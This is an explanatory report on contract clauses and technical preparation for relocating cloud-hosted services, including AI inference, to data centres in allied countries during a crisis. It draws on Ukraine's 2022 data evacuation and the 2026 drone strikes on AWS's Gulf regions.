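# Contract clauses for moving cloud workloads to allied countries in a crisis

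## What a crisis relocation clause is and how cloud contracts fix location

A crisis relocation clause in a cloud contract lets a customer move data, applications and AI systems to a data centre in another country, agreed in advance, within hours or days. For example, a ministry might sort emergency calls with an AI service hosted in a domestic cloud region, a named area where its provider operates a group of data centres. If the ministry learns one evening that an attack may destroy the region overnight, it will want the service running abroad the next day.

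Whether that works depends almost entirely on arrangements made before Tuesday. The contract must give the ministry the right to use the provider's data centres in the second country and, unless the ministry accepts the risk that no machines will be free, guaranteed capacity there. The law must allow the callers' personal data to leave the country, and rights in the AI model can also be an obstacle. UNCITRAL's *Notes on the Main Issues of Cloud Computing Contracts* (2019), a guide from the secretariat of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, warns that some licences require the user to keep licensed content on its own servers, and that in some jurisdictions even a backup copy in the cloud may need the rights owner's prior authorisation. Export controls may also restrict the transfer of software to particular countries.

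The list of engineering requirements is longer. A recent copy of the data must already be abroad, along with the application, the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model) and the keys that decrypt all of it. Chips suited to inference (running the trained model to produce answers) must be available. Staff need a way to log in, and requests to the model need a route to the new site. A ministry that has negotiated a perfect clause but copied nothing may find in a crisis that its data is gone before it can be moved.

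### Regions, zones and the control plane

A handful of companies, known as hyperscalers, run cloud data centres worldwide. The best known are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google. AWS describes each of its regions as a separate geographic area, isolated from the others so that a fault in one does not spread. Each region contains several availability zones, and each zone has one or more data centres with their own power and network connections. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, the zones of a region are up to about 100 km apart. That is far enough to keep one fire or flood from hitting two of them, but close enough for synchronous replication, which writes every change in two places at almost the same time.

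AWS lists power and water failures, cut fibre, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods as shared hazards. The list does not include armed attack, and 100 km is a short distance for a missile. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports that Iranian strikes in 2026 disabled two of the three zones in AWS's Emirati region at once. AWS believes that most customers can meet their resilience goals inside a single region (*Regional services*). That may well be right for ordinary faults, but a ministry that fears an attack on the whole country needs a second region outside it. The ministry would have to set up any replication to that region itself, because AWS lets customers replicate some types of resource between regions but does not do it for them.

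Customers create, change and move their resources through the provider's management systems, called the control plane. The data plane does the actual work, such as running a machine or answering requests to a disk. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains that control planes are more complicated than data planes and statistically more likely to fail. To start one virtual machine, the control plane has to find a physical host with spare capacity, connect the machine to the network, prepare its storage and issue credentials, among other tasks.

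Some of these management functions run from one place for customers almost everywhere. According to AWS's *Global services*, the control planes for user permissions and public internet addresses, both of which matter in an evacuation, run only in the us-east-1 region in Virginia. If that region fails, existing permissions and addresses keep working, but customers may be unable to create or change any. AWS therefore advises customers to keep such changes out of their recovery plans and to set up storage, traffic routing and emergency logins beforehand. Even editing an address record to point to the foreign site is such a change. Automatic health checks avoid the problem because they belong to the data plane and AWS runs them from eight regions.

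The same reasoning applies to spare capacity. AWS's *Static stability* recommends that customers start it in advance rather than try to launch it during a failure, because a machine that is already running no longer needs the control plane. The ministry's failover (switching the service from the failed site to a standby site) would then mean redirecting calls to a system that is already on.

### Who has to arrange the second site

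Providers leave most of this work to the customer. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model for Resiliency* makes AWS responsible for the hardware, software, networks and buildings that run its services. The customer must handle backup, replication and disaster planning, and know the quotas that limit its usage. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility for reliability* divides the work in much the same way. Microsoft offers more than 70 regions and tools for spreading a service across them, but calls the customer "entirely responsible" for selecting and using what it needs. The customer must also ensure that its design follows any rules on where data may be stored. Microsoft rehearses the loss of a full region, but those drills test its own services, so the ministry still has to test whether its call-sorting application would survive such a loss.

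A customer that rents virtual machines configures nearly everything itself, while one that buys finished software makes few of these choices. The difference is large for AI. If the ministry uses its model only through the provider's ready-made service, it may have no model weights to move, and it then depends on the provider offering the same model in the receiving country.

A hyperscaler's customer can therefore often start using a second region abroad in normal times without a special clause. Ordinary terms do not oblige the provider to reserve machines for it there, help with the move, or serve it before other customers leaving the same region. A relocation clause can create those duties. It can also settle who at the customer may order the move, and lift the domestic-only restriction that many public bodies write into their contracts.

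### Which document fixes location

A cloud contract usually consists of several documents, whose names vary. The master agreement covers general matters such as liability and termination, and the service terms add rules for particular products. A data processing agreement governs how the provider handles personal data for the customer. It normally also covers the use of sub-processors, which are outside companies the provider uses to handle that data. The order form records what the customer is buying and the price.

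The service level agreement sets the measures the parties use to judge performance. UNCITRAL includes two that recur in discussions of relocation. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest time a service may be down. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the largest amount of recent data, measured in time, that the customer may lose. If the ministry copies its call records abroad every hour, it cannot promise an RPO of less than an hour.

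Any of these documents can set the location. AWS does it in the master agreement, where the customer specifies the regions and AWS agrees not to move content out of them unless the law or a binding government order requires it. *Provision record*, from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, shows that the sentence on the customer's choice was still there in a version dated 14 August 2026. Google does it in its service terms. The Japanese text of Google Cloud's terms, *サービス固有の規約*, lets the customer of a listed service select a region or a group of regions and says Google will store the data only there. Neither company's wording names a country. The customer picks the location in its account settings, and the contract commits the company to that choice. On Tuesday night, then, AWS will not move the ministry's data out of those regions on its own initiative, and doing so without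 a legal order would break the contract.

UNCITRAL notes that other providers' standard terms may reserve the right to store data in any country where they or their subcontractors operate. A customer with enough bargaining power can negotiate a limit in the service level agreement. One version that UNCITRAL suggests forbids moving the data out of a given country but allows a duplicate in one specified third country. This covers about half of what a relocation clause needs, since it permits the copy but leaves open whether anyone may run a service from it.

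Before drafting a relocation clause, a ministry should check which contract documents take precedence. At AWS, the service terms prevail over the master agreement, and AWS does not accept terms that a customer adds to an order. A relocation clause written into a purchase order therefore probably has no effect. The ministry needs an amendment that AWS has signed and that takes precedence over both the service terms and the master agreement.

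### Residency, localisation and sovereignty

Data residency is a commitment, by contract or policy, to store or process data in a particular country. A bank that selects a Frankfurt region because its clients want their records kept in Germany has made such a commitment, and it can choose a different country next year if its promises to those clients allow it.

Data localisation is a legal requirement that data stay within a country. UNCITRAL stresses that a contract cannot override localisation law, so if a statute keeps the population register on national soil, the ministry and its provider cannot agree to move it abroad. Someone with the power to change or suspend the statute must do so first, as Ukraine's legislature did in 2022. Many writers use "residency" for both localisation law and a customer's own policy on where its data is kept. Christian, for example, describes Gulf customers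 with "data residency requirements" who could not legally move to a working region abroad. Anyone drafting a clause should check which meaning is intended, since a customer can waive its own policy but not a statute.

Data sovereignty concerns which state's law and courts control data, wherever it is held. Suppose a ministry keeps a copy of its records in Dublin with an American provider. Irish and EU law apply to the data centre, an American court may be able to order the provider to produce the data, and the ministry's own government will still regard the records as its own. A move abroad can satisfy every residency promise and localisation statute and still expose the data to a court that previously had no jurisdiction over it.

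### Relocating, switching and backing up

Relocating with the same provider changes only the cloud region. A move within hours is conceivable only because the ministry keeps its accounts, tools and data formats. However, the ministry still depends on one company and on that company's home government.

Switching to another provider removes that dependence but takes much more work. UNCITRAL lists several obstacles: data in formats that other systems cannot use, programs that need rewriting for the new provider's interfaces, licences that need amending, and staff who need retraining. Because this work takes time, a customer that wants to be able to switch in a crisis has to build a second version of its service with the other provider in advance and keep it up to date.

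A backup protects the ministry against losing its records, but the ministry cannot use it to run an emergency call service until someone supplies machines, software and keys. UNCITRAL suggests that customers consider keeping at least one usable copy beyond the control, reach or influence of the provider and its subcontractors. A backup in another of the same provider's regions would still be under the provider's control.

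### Three kinds of crisis

In the ministry's case, the threat is physical destruction. The provider is willing and the contract is in force, but the machines may be destroyed by morning, and data cannot be copied from them after that. The clause therefore needs a trigger (the event or decision that brings it into force) that can be met by a warning, before any damage occurs. Timing is less critical if a copy is already kept abroad. Relocation with the same provider suits this crisis well, provided the clause deals with force majeure, the contract term that excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent it from performing. Standard versions often include war, so the clause should state that war at home does not by itself excuse the provider from performing in the receiving country.

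In a legal or political cut-off, the data centres still work, but sanctions or a government order stop the provider from serving the customer. AWS may terminate an account immediately to comply with the law or with requests from governmental entities, and its usual 30-day period for retrieving content does not apply after such a termination. A second region with the same company is then of little use, because the customer can lose both at once. The customer is better protected if a provider that the government behind the cut-off cannot command holds a copy of the data and the keys, and runs a standby service. The ministry has to sign a contract with that provider before a crisis, because no clause in the first contract can oblige the original provider to break the law.

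Even when the law permits the move and the data is already abroad, a relocation plan can fail because the receiving region has no suitable machines free. This may happen without an attack, when demand for AI chips exceeds supply, or after one, when every customer of the lost region requests machines in a nearby region within the same hour. Permission to relocate doesn't guarantee capacity, so the ministry needs either a capacity reservation, which is a paid commitment by the provider to keep given machines available in a given place, or a smaller version of the service that can run on whatever machines are free.

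### What "allied" can mean

Governments that discuss moving workloads abroad tend to speak of "allied countries", a term with at least three meanings that cover different states. In the military sense, an ally is a country bound by a defence treaty such as NATO's. Such a country has a reason to protect a ministry's servers and resist pressure to switch them off, but the treaty does not determine whether personal data may be sent there. Turkey is Poland's NATO ally but is outside the European Union, so a Polish ministry cannot send personal data there on the same terms as to Austria, an EU member.

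Vienna belongs to a different group, locations within the same legal area. EU countries share one data protection regulation, and their courts enforce each other's judgments with little formality, which helps if the provider fails to perform. But Austria is militarily neutral, which may count against it for a government that wants its evacuated systems under a defence guarantee.

The widest meaning of "allied country" covers countries whose data protection the European Commission has formally recognised as adequate. Organisations in the EU can send personal data to these countries without separate authorisation. Argentina has this status, though it has no duty to defend any European state. Adequacy applies only to personal data, so it doesn't cover classified files or export-controlled software. It can also end, and the EU's Court of Justice has twice struck down adequacy decisions for the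 United States. If a clause refers only to "an allied country", the parties must choose among these meanings during the emergency. It is safer to name the countries, the provider's regions within them, and the order in which the ministry will try them.

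## Two evacuations: Ukraine in 2022 and the Gulf in 2026

Customers have evacuated computing from a war zone on a large scale at least twice. In 2022 Ukraine's government copied state registers from domestic servers to AWS data centres abroad. In 2026 Iranian attacks damaged AWS regions in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and customers had to move their workloads from those regions to others. A ministry that sorts emergency calls in a domestic cloud region would be in the same position as the Gulf customers. The Ukrainian case still shows roughly how long a large copy takes, even when the original servers keep working.

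### Ukraine in 2022

Ukrainian law required most government data to stay on servers inside the country until parliament changed it about a week before Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. On the day of the invasion, Liam Maxwell, who ran AWS's work with governments, had lunch with Ambassador Vadym Prystaiko at the Ukrainian embassy in London. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud*, they used pen and paper to list the most essential data, including the population register, property ownership, tax payments, bank records, education registries and anti-corruption databases.

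Ukraine made the first copies on Snowballs, AWS's rugged, suitcase-sized storage devices. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that Maxwell's team sent three of them from Dublin to Poland. Amazon says they arrived in Kraków on Saturday morning and reached their destinations in Ukraine late that night and early on Sunday. Ukrainian officials took them across the border. The devices therefore arrived about two and a half days after the lunch in London, and nobody could start copying data onto them before then.

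Three Snowballs could have carried only a small part of the data Ukraine eventually moved. Each holds up to 80 terabytes, according to the Los Angeles Times, so three hold up to 240. By the fourth month of the war, Amazon put the total at more than 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes), over 40 times that capacity. The rest must have travelled over networks or in further device loads. The Los Angeles Times reports that much of the data went over secure connections and that loaded Snowballs also went back to Amazon. Maxwell, citing security, would not tell The Stack whether the devices had left Ukraine again, so the share of the data that went by each route is unknown.

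The most detailed figures are for PrivatBank, which serves about 40% of Ukrainians. Amazon reports that the bank moved 270 applications and 4 petabytes of client data from 3,500 servers in less than 45 days, an average of at least 89 terabytes a day. That is quick for a bank of its size, but a relocation clause allows only hours or days, so a customer with that much data would have to rely on copies it had already made.

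Nearly all of these figures come from Amazon or Ukrainian officials, and they do not fully agree. Amazon counted 42 government authorities and 24 universities in the first months. Later that year, the Los Angeles Times reported 27 ministries and 18 universities but still gave the volume as 10 million gigabytes (10 petabytes). "Authorities" may be a wider category than "ministries", but the number of universities should not have fallen, so the newspaper may have used an older list. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, said that AWS had saved the country's government and economy, but he was speaking at AWS's own conference on 30 November 2022, the day the two sides signed a new memorandum. Neither Amazon nor the newspaper names a register that survived only because a copy existed abroad. There is little reason to doubt that a very large transfer took place, but the evidence for its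 exact size and effect comes from the participants.

A relocation clause could hardly have played a role, because the data was on local servers, not in a provider's cloud region. Amazon describes its part as a response to a public call for help. Maxwell had worked with Ukraine for years and AWS had been helping Ukrainian organisations with their cyber defences, which gave the company a head start. It also trained Ukrainian staff to use its systems. The Los Angeles Times puts the cost of Amazon's whole Ukraine effort at about $75 million by late 2022, apparently at the company's own expense, which an ordinary customer cannot plan on.

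### The strikes on AWS's Gulf regions

The war in the Gulf began on 28 February 2026. After American and Israeli attacks, Iran struck Israel and Gulf states that host American bases. At about 4:30 p.m. UAE time on 1 March, something hit a data centre in one of the three availability zones of AWS's UAE region. In its first notice, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*, AWS said only that "objects" had caused "sparks and fire". Customers soon reported problems in a second zone.

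The Bahraini region began to fail the next morning. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a timestamped copy of AWS's status posts, puts the start of the incident at 05:56 UTC on 2 March. It was still the evening of 1 March at AWS's headquarters in Seattle, which may be why some accounts date both attacks to that day.

AWS did not publicly attribute the damage to drones until 00:22 UTC on 3 March, almost 36 hours after the first impact. It then wrote that drones had directly struck two of its sites in the UAE and that another drone had damaged a site in Bahrain by landing nearby. A customer whose relocation clause took effect only when the provider confirmed an attack would have had to wait those 36 hours to use it.

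The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and in some cases water from the fire-fighting caused further damage. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a Czech article, gives more detail from an internal AWS document that Business Insider obtained. One Dubai site took a direct hit that put 14 racks (cabinets of servers) out of operation and affected five more. Water entered the building and the cooling failed. A second site had an indirect hit and a small fire, which does not quite match AWS's public statement that drones struck two sites directly. If the rack figures are right, wrecked servers were only part of the problem, because AWS also had to repair the structure, power and cooling before it could safely use the surviving machines.

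*Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, explaining that AWS is built to lose a single data centre without much effect, but that after several losses there may not be enough capacity left for all the work. This is roughly what happened in the UAE. The third zone stayed up but did not take over from the two damaged ones. Some of its services depended on them, and AWS limited how many new virtual machines customers could start anywhere in the region.

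By 3 March customers could again save new files to S3, AWS's main storage service, and read them back. But access to files from before the strikes was still unreliable, and AWS said that restoring it fully depended on repairing the buildings. Customers trying to leave needed to take those older files with them.

The nearest region was also disrupted. On 2 March, the software company Kong tried to move its services to Bahrain but found that critical AWS services there were not responding (*Major outage in Konnect Middle East region*, 2026). The same day, Red Hat, another software company, recommended that customers in the UAE restore their backups further away, ideally in Europe (*AWS Outage*, 2026).

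### How long customers could still leave Bahrain

Only one zone of AWS's Bahrain region failed on 2 March, and customers could still get their data out of the rest of the region for about three weeks. AWS's public posts cover only the first two days, because on 3 March it switched to notifying affected customers directly. Two software companies that served their own customers from Bahrain kept public logs for longer. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) covers a database service, and Elastic's *Connectivity disruption for AWS Bahrain (me-south-1)* (2026) covers a search service. Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* reproduces the public posts that AWS resumed at the end of April.

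| Date (times in UTC) | Event or advice in Bahrain | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 05:56 | AWS investigates errors in one zone | Pingoru |
| 2 March, 09:03 | AWS recommends the region's other zones | Pingoru |
| 2 March, 22:29 | AWS suggests that customers who can back up data outside the region consider it | Pingoru |
| 3 March, 00:22 | AWS attributes the damage to drones and suggests moving to another region | Pingoru |
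| 3 March, 16:40 | AWS strongly recommends moving now and ends its regular public updates | Pingoru |
| 24 March, 09:29 | Elastic reports a possible further disruption | Elastic |
| 26 March, 21:35 | MongoDB reports that customers cannot modify their databases | MongoDB |
| 1 April, 16:02 | MongoDB reports that databases are down and that customers can neither move nor restore them | MongoDB |
| 2 April | Elastic stops offering Bahrain for new deployments | Elastic |
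| 30 April | AWS calls the region unavailable and expects repairs to take several months | Sentivel |
| 15 September | AWS gives up on data held only in Bahrain | Sentivel |

For the first day and a half, AWS treated moving within Bahrain as a reasonable response, and on the afternoon of 3 March it was still recommending the unaffected zones alongside other regions. That is good advice for a power cut, but a customer who had only moved to another Bahraini zone was still in the region when the second zone failed.

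Amazon acknowledged in late March that the conflict had disrupted the region again, and asked customers to keep moving out. Mobile Europe's *AWS sees 60 services go down in Bahrain* reports that Reuters attributed the new disruption to drone activity, although nobody had made public exactly what happened. AWS later dated the loss of the second zone, and with it the region, to April, but MongoDB's customers had lost control of their databases by 26 March. Both dates may be correct, since a database service can lose its management functions while some machines in the region keep running. Someone planning an evacuation should use the earlier date. These customers had a little over three weeks to leave after AWS first suggested it, and their time ran out several days before the date AWS gives for the loss of the region.

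MongoDB gave its customers in Bahrain little warning before they lost the ability to modify their databases. On 2 March it advised customers to copy their Bahraini backups to another region and set out three options for the databases themselves, one of which was to wait for AWS's repairs. Over the next three weeks it only encouraged customers to consider other regions, and on 25 March it said it expected this guidance to stay the same for the immediate future. Thirty hours later it strongly recommended that customers move at once, and in the same notice it told those in Bahrain that they could no longer modify their databases. AWS had used equally strong words on 3 March, so customers who read both companies' notices had more reason to hurry than those who read only MongoDB's.

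It is unclear how many customers had left by then. Amazon wrote in late March that "a large number" were already running their applications elsewhere, and in September AWS claimed that most Bahraini customers had moved before the region failed. Neither statement gave a count. The customers who moved may not have held most of the data, since a small business can usually leave faster than a bank. Some customers may have had to stay, for instance because a law or their own contracts required them to keep the data in Bahrain.

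By early April, an internal AWS memo described zones in Dubai and Bahrain as "hard down" and likely to remain unavailable for an extended period, according to Kantrowitz (2026), who writes the newsletter Big Technology. AWS was trying to free and reserve capacity in the damaged regions for customers, and it told its own staff to give both regions lower priority. This is the only report of AWS reserving capacity for customers during the crisis, and that capacity was in the regions customers were supposed to be leaving.

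### Repair notices and lost data

In another public update on 30 April, AWS said it expected repairs in both countries to take several months. It told customers to move whatever they could still access and restore the rest from backups elsewhere, and said it would not bill them for the time being. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported 37 disrupted services in the UAE that week. Some workloads there still ran normally, but AWS no longer considered the region reliable enough to support customers' applications.

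Status pages marked two incidents as resolved while the problems continued. Pingoru lists the Bahraini incident as resolved on 21 April, after 50 days, but AWS described the region as unavailable nine days later. MongoDB marked its incident as resolved on 3 September, explaining in the same post that the problem was continuing and that it only wanted to tidy up the page. A contract that ends a provider's emergency duties when an incident is "resolved" would need to define that word.

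On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore some of the data. The loss covers whatever customers had kept only in the UAE zone mec1-az2 or only in the Bahrain region. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* describes both losses as permanent. AWS was more definite about Bahrain, where it had "exhausted every option", according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. AWS was still trying to recover data in the other two UAE zones.

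The Bahraini loss matters most for backup design. AWS conceded that the damage exceeded what its multi-zone services are built to withstand. A business that had spread its records across the region's zones, as providers recommend for ordinary faults, could therefore lose them just as easily as one that had kept everything in one place. Only a copy outside Bahrain made a difference, and the customer had to make it while the data was still readable. For data held only in mec1-az2, that may have meant before the drone arrived, one day into the war.

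According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, cruise missiles hit the Bahraini site months after the first strikes, and Iranian state media claimed that the site was destroyed. AWS's public posts mention no such attack. In 2022, Maxwell told the Los Angeles Times, "You can't take out the cloud with a cruise missile." He was talking about data that AWS had distributed around the world, and he may still be right about that data, but data stored in only one region doesn't have that protection.

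Neither region had recovered by the autumn. Elastic told customers on 21 September to assume that Bahrain would be unavailable for the foreseeable future. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), published on 26 October, found no progress since AWS's September statements and reported new Iranian threats against companies that work with Western AI firms. On 18 November, Sentivel's copy of AWS's status feed still showed a major outage in both regions and no newer post. AWS has promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

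### What happened to particular customers

Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app used across the Gulf, is the best-known success. It moved its systems to another region overnight and announced a full recovery the next day, according to Centrum.cz. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* dates the co-founder's confirmation to Tuesday 3 March. If the outage began with the first strike on Sunday afternoon, it lasted more than a day, although the move took one night. Neither report explains what Careem had prepared. Moving a large app overnight would be very hard without recent copies of its data outside the damaged zones, but Careem may also have been able to read some of its data in the UAE.

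Other companies recovered within days. EnterpriseAM lists the delivery service Talabat, the trading app Sarwa and the payment firms Alaan and Hubpay among those back online, and reports that affected services were returning as they moved to AWS sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. EnterpriseAM also had to move its own website to AWS servers in another jurisdiction. It found that some data was missing and restored it by hand from its local systems. A similar gap would be more serious for a payment firm, which would have to work out which transactions had gone through.

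The loss of Bahrain mattered little to Oh Dear, which checks whether its clients' websites are online. *Retiring our Bahrain uptime checker location* (Geniar, 2026) explains that the company ran its checks from several places and had a second location confirm each alarm. For clients checked from Bahrain, the second location was usually Bangalore, some 2,700 km away. Nothing broke when Bahrain became unreachable, and the company later moved the affected clients' main checks to Bangalore. A service like this is far simpler to move than a bank because it keeps little in Bahrain that would need rescuing.

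Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank (ADCB) was without its mobile app and contact centre for 48 hours. Khan reports in *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48-hour disruption* that the bank restored the app on Wednesday 4 March. Branches, cash machines, browser-based internet banking and corporate platforms kept working. The bank did not name the cause, and Khan could not establish whether the fire at AWS was to blame. Reuters reported, citing an unnamed source, that the AWS outages had affected some banking operations. ADCB's outage may therefore be connected to them, but it is weak evidence about relocation because the bank never disclosed where the app had been running or whether it moved anything to restore it.

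Among publicly documented cases, customers of the software companies in Bahrain fared worst. From 1 April, MongoDB told them there were no recovery options for data stored only there. It kept helping customers case by case, but its support staff could not copy databases they could no longer reach. On 2 March, it had said that customers whose databases already spanned several regions might see little or no effect.

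### What got the data out

Ukraine had to move from its own servers to a cloud that most of its offices did not yet use, so it needed new accounts, new hardware and staff training. Gulf customers already had AWS accounts and could open a new region from their settings as long as the control plane was working. But Ukraine had months to copy its data because its servers kept working, while the strikes in the Gulf cut off part of the data at the very start.

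No known report describes anyone invoking a relocation clause in either crisis. In its public posts on the Gulf, AWS advised customers to carry out their own recovery plans and offered them support. It cited no contract term that obliged it to help or gave anyone priority in another region. Such terms may still exist, because large cloud contracts are usually confidential and a bank that invoked one would have little reason to announce it. But the successes on record came from customers using copies they already had outside the region, or making new ones while they could still read the data. In April, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, also credited customers' ability to keep data in several locations. Without that, he said in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AWS CEO Remains Bullish on Middle East Despite Drone Strikes*, they would have been down "for months and months".

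AWS helped its Gulf customers partly out of goodwill and partly out of self-interest, since it kept the business of those who moved from Bahrain to Frankfurt. It assigned engineers to the tools that customers needed for backing up and moving. A clause might have added little for Careem, which moved without one. It would have been more useful to a customer that needed someone to authorise the move on 3 March, or whose board would not agree to leave without guaranteed machines abroad. Nobody has reported how many Bahraini customers hesitated for these reasons.

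The public record also favours companies that succeeded. Careem announced its return because it wanted its users back, while companies that lose their records rarely publicise it. Help Net Security and The Times of Israel reported the permanent losses in September but named no customer that had suffered one. Centrum.cz contrasts firms that reacted immediately with firms that hesitated and are still waiting. Speed certainly helped in Bahrain, but it may have made no difference in mec1-az2, because no team could copy data from a zone that had already failed.

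Since the strikes, some customers have begun to ask for something closer to a relocation clause. In The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026), Oracle executive Cormac Watters describes talks with Gulf customers about a "digital embassy". Oracle would run a sovereign cloud in Abu Dhabi, for example, and could transfer it to another country if a threat arose, without the customer losing sovereignty. Watters thinks this is feasible today, but says banks and some other customers would need their regulators' approval. He has a product to sell, and he gives no example of a customer that has signed such a contract or tested the move.

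Neither evacuation is known to have included a large AI system. Ukraine's list in 2022 consisted of registers and records. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article in an AI newsletter, lists banking, payments, ride-hailing, food delivery and business software among the services the strikes disrupted. It also reports that the American military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but the military did not disclose whether the attacks had affected its operations. Copying a model's weights would probably have been one of the easier tasks. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, and forty copies would fit on one of the Snowballs sent to Ukraine. Running the model abroad would also have required suitable chips, and nothing published about Ukraine or the Gulf indicates whether a customer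 could have found them at a few hours' notice.

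## Deciding what must move, copying it in advance and testing the move

Before the ministry can copy its call-sorting service abroad, as the successful Gulf companies did with their own, it has to know what the service consists of. The model weights are the obvious part, but the service also depends on many smaller things, several of which can keep it from starting abroad.

### Listing the parts

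Model weights rarely change, and neither do software images, which are packaged copies of programs with the system files and settings they need to run. The ministry can copy the weights and images abroad whenever it releases a new version, and send nothing more until the next release.

The retrieval database changes more often. It holds documents, such as lists of hospitals and their specialities, that the software searches before the model answers. The search usually compares vectors, which are strings of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage. A separate embedding model produces these vectors, and they are useless with any other embedding model. If the receiving region lacks the embedding model the ministry used, staff will have to process every document again before searches work, so that model needs its own line in the inventory.

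Live records cover open calls and the ambulances assigned to them. They take up little space but change every second, so a ten-minute-old copy may show an ambulance as free when it is already on its way to a call. Logs and call recordings are much larger, and dispatchers need few of them on the first night, although the ministry may have a legal duty to keep them.

Encryption keys, identity services and network addresses take up almost no space, but the service cannot run without them. An identity service checks who is logging in and what that person may do. Other organisations may also rely on the existing addresses. If an ambulance service's firewall accepts messages only from listed addresses, it will reject messages from the ministry's new site until someone adds that site's addresses to the list.

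The ministry may also use a model that another company runs and the ministry reaches over the network. The ministry has nothing to copy in that case, so the inventory should list the exact model version, the regions that offer it, the limits on the ministry's account in each region, and a substitute, such as a smaller model whose weights the ministry holds.

Staff are unlikely to remember all of this. Recording every connection the service makes is more reliable, if it continues for at least a month to catch the jobs that run only at month's end.

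### Setting RTO and RPO

To set the RTO, the longest time the service may be down, the ministry should ask its dispatchers how long they can sort calls by hand before the queue becomes dangerous. Suppose they say 30 minutes. That limit applies to the whole service, so consecutive steps must fit within it together. If the duty officer needs 10 minutes to decide, staff need 10 to check the new site and requests take another 5 to start reaching it, only 5 minutes remain for switching the database. AWS's *Disaster recovery options in the cloud* puts that switch at a few minutes, including a restart, for most of its managed relational databases, so an ordinary database might just fit. Aurora global database, which keeps copies in several regions, needs less than one minute.

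The RPO, the largest amount of recent data that may be lost, depends on how hard the data would be to recreate. If the newest model weights are missing, the ministry can run the previous version, which met its needs a month ago. But losing the last minute of live records may leave a dispatcher without a caller's address.

The ministry's targets might look like this, with sizes chosen for illustration:

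| Part | Size and rate of change | RTO | RPO | How to keep it abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 2 TB, new version every few months | 5 minutes | Previous version | Copy at each release and keep loaded |
| Software images and settings | Tens of gigabytes, weekly changes | 5 minutes | Previous version | Release to both regions together |
| Retrieval database and embedding model | Hundreds of gigabytes, daily changes | 1 hour | 24 hours | Nightly copy |
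| Live records | A few gigabytes, constant changes | 5 minutes | Seconds | Continuous replication and hourly backups |
| Logs and recordings | 500 TB, 5 TB of changes a day | 1 week | 1 hour | Continuous replication to cheap storage |
| Encryption keys | Kilobytes, occasional changes | Ready beforehand | No loss | Second usable key abroad |
| Identity service | Megabytes, daily changes | Ready beforehand | 1 hour | Second instance and emergency accounts |
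| Network addresses | Kilobytes, rare changes | 5 minutes | No loss | Automatic switching set up beforehand |
| Outside model service | Nothing to copy | 5 minutes | Not applicable | Active account in the second region, or a substitute |

Parts with different RPOs still have to work together. For example, a live record may refer to a clinic that staff added to the retrieval database at noon, while the copy of that database abroad dates from the previous night. The software should then keep running and flag the missing entry. If it crashes instead, the ministry will have to copy the retrieval database more often than the documents alone would justify.

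### Four standby arrangements

For each part, the ministry can pay for anything from a stored backup to a complete second service. AWS's *Defining your DR strategy* gives planning figures for four arrangements, counting both the application and its database:

| Arrangement | AWS's name | What is ready abroad | Data loss | Recovery time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup only | Backup and restore | Stored copies | Hours | Under 24 hours | Low |
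| Minimal standby | Pilot light | Running databases, application servers switched off | Tens of minutes | Tens of minutes | Medium |
| Scaled-down running copy | Warm standby | The whole service at reduced size | Minutes | Minutes | High |
| Two sites running together | Multi-site active/active | The whole service at full size | Near zero | Zero or near zero | Highest |

AWS does not promise these times, and a customer relying on backups alone can easily miss them because it has to rebuild the network, permissions and machines before restoring any data. AWS's backup tool saves a virtual machine's type, network, security settings and permissions, but according to AWS it uses them only for a restore within the same region. Staff have to supply those details for a move abroad. AWS recommends writing the whole setup as code so that a script can rebuild it in another region.

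A minimal standby avoids most of the rebuilding, but it can't answer requests until someone starts the application servers. Starting them requires a working control plane and free machines, which other customers may be requesting at the same time. An AI server also has to load its model after starting. Reading 2 TB from storage at 10 Gbit/s takes about 27 minutes, nearly all of the dispatchers' half hour.

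A scaled-down copy is already serving callers, or can do so at once, but it can handle fewer of them. If the ministry normally runs eight groups of inference machines and keeps two abroad, those two can serve a quarter of its usual load while more machines start. The ministry might reserve them for the most urgent calls. AWS warns customers to raise their quotas in the second region beforehand, because a low account limit can prevent the service from growing even when machines are free.

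Two full sites give the fastest recovery, but they complicate the database. One AWS product lets both regions accept changes and keeps the latest when they conflict, so if two dispatchers assign different ambulances to the same call at the same moment, one assignment is lost. The ministry could avoid this by sending all changes to one region, or by having each region handle its own districts. AWS says most customers who build a complete second site also use it for daily traffic.

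None of the last three arrangements removes the need for backups. Continuous replication copies corrupted records along with good ones, and an enemy who is firing at data centres may also be attacking the software. The ministry therefore needs older versions it can restore, stored abroad with the replica.

A scaled-down running copy is probably the right choice for call sorting because it meets the half-hour limit and does not depend on starting machines during the attack. Monthly statistics can wait for a restore from backup, so keeping servers running abroad for them would be wasteful.

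### Why inference can move before training

During inference, the model's weights stay the same and each request is largely independent of the others. One group of machines with enough memory to hold the model can start answering requests, and a second group can join an hour later. If too few machines are available, a smaller model can handle some of the requests.

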